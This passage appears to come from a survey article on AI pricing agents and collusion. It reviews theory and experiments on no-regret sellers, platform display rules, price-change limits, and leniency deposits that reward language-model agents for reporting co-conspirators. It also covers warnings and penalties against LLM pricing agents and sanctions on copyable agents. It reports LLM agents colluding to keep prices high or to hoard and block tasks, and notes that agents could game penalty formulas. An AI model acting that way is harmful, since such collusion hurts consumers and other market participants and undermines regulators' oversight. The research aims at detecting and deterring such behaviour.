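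*c* + *c* ln(1/*c*) = (1 + ln *N*)/*N*.

That is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. If the median seller switches instead, the same argument gives about 0.47 with ten sellers.

The theorem depends on which seller switches. Collina and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which the price stays close to 1 after the most profitable seller switches, no matter how many other sellers there are. They suggest that a regulator may do better to require no-regret behavior from low-profit sellers than to focus on the most successful ones.

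The theorem also fails if the remaining sellers adapt. Once they know who switched and to what strategy, they can form a new equilibrium with a price close to 1. Several no-regret sellers, however, limit the price whatever the other sellers do. With *M* of them, the price is at most about *M*/*e*^(*M*−1), which is 0.74 for two, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five. An authority could therefore get most of the benefit by requiring no-regret pricing from a handful of sellers instead of the whole market.

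These results are theoretical and assume a market where buyers always choose the cheapest offer. Sellers also have no financial reason to switch, since their agents already earn at least as much as a no-regret strategy would. They would need another motive, such as distrust of the software or pressure from a regulator. Collina and colleagues cite laboratory evidence consistent with the theorem. In two experiments, prices rose as more sellers adopted AI agents, and in a third, markets that mixed people and agents were sometimes cheaper than markets with people only.

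### Rewarding price cuts with customers

Online marketplaces influence competition by choosing which products to show. Amazon's "buy box", for example, shows shoppers one seller of a product, and that seller may receive 80% or more of the demand. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that give sellers more exposure when they cut prices.

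The simpler rule shows shoppers only the cheapest few sellers. This makes undercutting more tempting, because a small price cut can win many more customers, but it doesn't stop patient sellers from colluding. If the platform shows one seller out of *n*, a cartel survives when the discount factor is at least 1 − 1/*n*. This is the same condition as for identical products, and sellers that change prices every day easily meet it. If the cartel survives, the rule harms shoppers, because they lose more from the smaller choice than they gain from the cartel's slightly lower price.

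In a 2020 draft, Johnson and colleagues tested the rule with Q-learning sellers in the two-seller game that Calvano and colleagues used. Without the rule, the average price was 1.68. When the rule limited every shopper to seeing one product, the price fell by 7%, but consumer surplus (what the purchases are worth to shoppers beyond what they pay) also fell by about 7%. When the products were much closer substitutes, the price fell by 8% and consumer surplus rose by 35%, because shoppers lost little by seeing only one. The researchers then varied how fast the programs learned and how long they experimented. A version of the rule that applied to 70% of shoppers helped consumers in about 14% of these settings with the original products and 82% with the closer substitutes.

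A second rule protects a seller that cuts its price from punishment by its rivals. The platform shows only the seller with the lowest price, and that seller keeps its place in later rounds unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a fixed cushion. Suppose the cushion is 0.30 and no seller will go below its cost of 1. In the two-seller game, a cartel would charge 1.80 under this rule and earn 55.2 per round, or 27.6 for each member. A member that cuts its price to 1.30 earns 28.3 every round from then on, because a rival would have to charge less than 1.00 to take its place. Each member therefore prefers to leave the cartel, however patient it is. Johnson and colleagues' proof also covers rivals willing to sell below cost to punish a price cut, but the cushion must then be larger.

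With Q-learning sellers, this second rule sometimes raised consumer surplus by more than 75% in the 2020 draft, even though the sellers placed a high value on future profit. The published version likewise concludes that the gains may depend on rules that use past behavior and treat sellers unequally. Such rules stop the sellers from taking turns winning customers and sharing the profit.

The drawback of the unequal treatment is that a new seller with slightly lower costs may be unable to beat the cushion. Sellers could also win the place with a low listed price and recover the money through delivery charges, so the platform would have to rank them by the full price. A platform also rarely knows its sellers' costs. *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) addresses this problem by having a platform learn one display rule that must work for sellers with either high or low costs.

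A platform may not want lower prices. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) points out that a monopoly platform that takes a commission on sales has a direct incentive to keep prices high. Whether steering is profitable depends on how the platform earns money and whether lower prices bring in enough extra sales. *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (2023) finds that the goal of a platform's recommender system significantly affects prices even when sellers use AI pricing. A regulator that finds high prices on a platform therefore has reason to examine the recommender system as well as the sellers' software.

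### Limiting how often agents act

A limit on price changes lets a seller that undercuts its rivals keep the extra customers longer, because the rivals can't respond as quickly. For software agents, the arguments about such limits rest mostly on theory and on experiments about speed, which give reasons both for and against them.

A practical limit on price changes, such as one a day or one a week, does little to weaken the threat of punishment when there are few sellers, because they would be patient enough to collude even if they set prices once a year. Johnson and colleagues describe the reverse case, comparing fast price adjustment to a high degree of patience.

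The stronger argument for a limit is that it delays learning. At one price a week, language-model sellers that need 300 rounds to coordinate would take almost six years, so an authority might finish an investigation before prices had fully risen. This advantage disappears if the agents can exchange messages and reach an agreement within a few rounds. Owners could also train their agents in a simulation first, although collusion learned with one partner often fails with another.

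A limit on price changes could raise prices if it applied only to some sellers, as differences in pricing speed do in Brown and MacKay's model. The limit should therefore apply to all sellers and let them change prices at the same time. They still could not respond promptly to a shortage or a change in costs.

Batch trading meets the last requirement, that agents act simultaneously. The operator collects orders over a short period and executes them together, so no agent can react to another within the batch. Friedman and Oprea's experiment offers indirect support, since players cooperated much less when they saw each other's choices only at fixed intervals.

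Batching can also help a cartel whose members have to infer cheating from noisy results, because a longer period gives them better evidence. Its effect therefore depends on what the operator publishes afterwards. A full list of orders would show exactly who had cheated, while a single market price reveals much less. For AI agents, Idowu and colleagues propose delaying or combining the published figures, among other measures.

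Restricting information can also make agreement harder. Idowu and colleagues describe a European case in which container shipping companies signaled price increases through public announcements. The European Commission had them stop publishing non-binding plans for future prices but did not fine them. Restrictions on publishing current prices are harder to justify because buyers need to compare offers. Disclosure can even increase competition, as it did when Banchio and Skrzypacz let Q-learning bidders see the rival's bid.

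### Paying agents to report each other

Leniency programs turn the members of a cartel against each other by rewarding the first to confess. In the European truck cartel, the manufacturer MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the Commission fined the other companies a total of €2.93 billion. Idowu and colleagues also cite American experience suggesting that paying individual whistleblowers a share of the fines can substantially increase the number of high-quality tips.

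*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar scheme on language-model agents that control simulated robots. Ten agents choose from a shared pool of tasks that pay 100 each, and two to five of them may collude to keep tasks for themselves or to block other robots. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins. An agent that reports its partners before they carry out the plan gets back its own deposit and receives theirs. To discourage false accusations, the reporting agent must put down a second deposit, which it loses if the accused agents don't behave as it reported.

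The deposit has to make reporting more profitable than staying in the group. The hardest case is a pair that takes over all *M* tasks. Each member then earns the profit on *M*/2 tasks, while a report earns only the partner's deposit. The deposit must therefore be at least

(*M*/2) × profit per task.

With 1,000 tasks paying 100 each, this could reach 50,000, minus the cost of doing the tasks. An honest agent in the simulation earned only about 7,000. Larger groups need smaller deposits, because a member of a group of five collects four of them.

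The language models stopped colluding at much lower deposits. With no deposit, all of them colluded. With as little randomness as possible in the models' answers, collusion stopped at a deposit of 1,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2,000 for DeepSeek-V3.2. With moderate randomness, DeepSeek's collusion rate fell below 5% only at 2,500, and with high randomness, the rates for all the models came close to zero only at 3,000 to 4,000. Liu and colleagues recommend a deposit of at least 2,000, which is more than a quarter of an honest agent's earnings. That amount worked in most of their tests, but it is far below what the worst-case formula could require, so an agent that calculated its profit from taking over all the tasks might still collude.

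The researchers also removed parts of the scheme one at a time:

- Without anonymity for the reporter, DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 rose from 63% to 85%.
- Without a reward, the collusion rate of ChatGPT-5.4 at a deposit of 500 rose from 53% to 67%. DeepSeek began to collude more again at very high deposits, and reached 53% at 4,000.
- Without the deposit on joining, every model colluded all the time.

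The anonymity protects reporters less than it appears to. Reporters sign with a cryptographic method that shows only that one of the ten agents sent the report, so an outsider has a one-in-ten chance of guessing which. But if only two agents took part in a secret plan, the accused one can easily guess who reported it. A larger group could punish a reporter without identifying it by collecting a deposit from each member and destroying all the deposits if anyone reports. Liu and colleagues consider deposits among colluders, but they assume the group must know which member to punish.

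The scheme also relies on a manager who can tell whether a report is true. The truth is fairly easy to check when a robot has agreed to block a doorway. In a test with real machines, a robot car obstructed one robotic arm so that another could collect both blocks, and it invited the two arms to bid for its help. But two sellers that have learned to keep prices high may have no plan to reveal. Idowu and colleagues point out that an agent may have no internal representation of collusion, in which case it can't decide to confess.

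Banerjee (2023) proposes a scheme that doesn't require a confession. The authority promises to make up the lost revenue of the first seller that departs from the high price, but only if the others then cut their own prices to punish it. In theory, the promise alone makes every seller want to cut first, and the authority never has to pay. In practice, sellers might take turns cutting prices to collect the money. Liu and colleagues' scheme is safer in this respect because the rewards come from the colluders' own deposits, so a group can't make money by reporting itself. Banerjee's promise would also have little effect on sellers that don't fear punishment and have just never tried a profitable price cut.

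### Warnings, penalties and a new competitor

The easiest measure is to change an agent's instructions. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compares a warning with two stronger measures in the two-seller game. Both sellers use DeepSeek-V3.1 with one of two prompt endings that Fish and colleagues wrote. Only the second ending mentions that undercutting increases sales.

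The first measure is a warning to the agents that someone is monitoring the market. The second deducts a penalty from a seller's profit when prices stay above the competitive level. The penalty grows with the average market price and with how much the seller has overcharged so far. The agents don't know the formula and see only their reduced profit. The third measure adds a seller that draws its price at random around 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Garra ran each combination seven times and measured prices over the last 50 of 300 rounds.

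| Measure | Price, first ending | Price, second ending | Collusion index, first ending | Collusion index, second ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 1.43 | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Random competitor | 1.33 | 1.29 | −0.37 | −0.57 |

With the first ending, the warning cut the index by more than half, but six of the seven runs still finished above the competitive price. With the second ending, prices were slightly higher with the warning than without it, perhaps by chance. Other wording may work better, as it did for Keppo and colleagues, but an owner that profits from high prices has little reason to use it. Software suppliers can also discourage price competition. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* studies pricing tools that warn sellers against "price wars" or offer price matching as a default.

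The penalty worked better and took only about 5% of the sellers' profit on average with the first ending. The agents' notes contain no clear sign that they noticed a regulator, so they probably responded to lower profits at high prices. Garra based the penalty on a model by Harrington, in which damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price an established cartel settles on, while fixed fines don't change it. Designers can apply the same idea during training. Idowu and colleagues suggest deducting reward for the last several steps that led to a collusive result, not only the final one. They also cite a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which collusion among Q-learning platforms fell nearly to zero when the penalty for pricing above the market average was large enough.

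Garra's penalty requires the authority to know the competitive price, which depends on costs the authority usually can't observe. If it underestimates a seller's costs, it will penalize prices set without collusion. Agents that work out the formula could also keep their prices just high enough for the extra profit to exceed the penalty.

The random competitor lowered prices the most, although it did not try to undercut the others. Part of the fall comes from ordinary competition, since a third seller lowers the competitive price from 1.47 to about 1.38. A third seller also leaves the original two with less to gain from collusion. Garra's index implies that their joint profit would have peaked at a price of roughly 1.55, compared with 1.92 without the newcomer. The two could still have colluded with each other, but in these runs both priced below the competitive level. Seven runs with one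 model are too few to show how often that would happen elsewhere. An authority would also have to find or finance a real business to fill this role.

### Sanctions on agents that can be copied

Penalties for people work partly because a person can't escape them by becoming someone else. In an Australian price-fixing case that Idowu and colleagues describe, a court fined two waste companies and banned their former chief executives from managing corporations for five years. But a developer whose agent loses access to a market can change 1% of the model's parameters and re-enter the agent under a new name. There is no accepted standard for how much a model has to change before it counts as a new one.

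A ban or a bad reputation should follow an agent's owner, which requires the market to know who owns each agent. Deposits help because the owner has to pay one for every new copy before it can trade. They don't help if the owner can withdraw the money before anyone discovers the collusion, so the market would have to hold it for as long as an investigation might take.

Deciding who deserves the penalty is also hard. Investigators can often trace a human cartel to the people who made the decisions, but they can rarely show which part of a model's training led to high prices. Suppose two shops buy the same pricing agent, give it ordinary instructions, and end up charging the monopoly price. Neither shop planned this, and the supplier may not have either. Idowu and colleagues warn that sanctions could punish companies for behavior they never programmed, or make agents avoid useful cooperation.

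Under a charge based only on prices, such as Garra's, each shop pays for its own overcharge whether or not it intended to collude, so it has a reason to look for a better agent. The authority has to defend its estimate of the competitive price, but it doesn't have to prove who was at fault.
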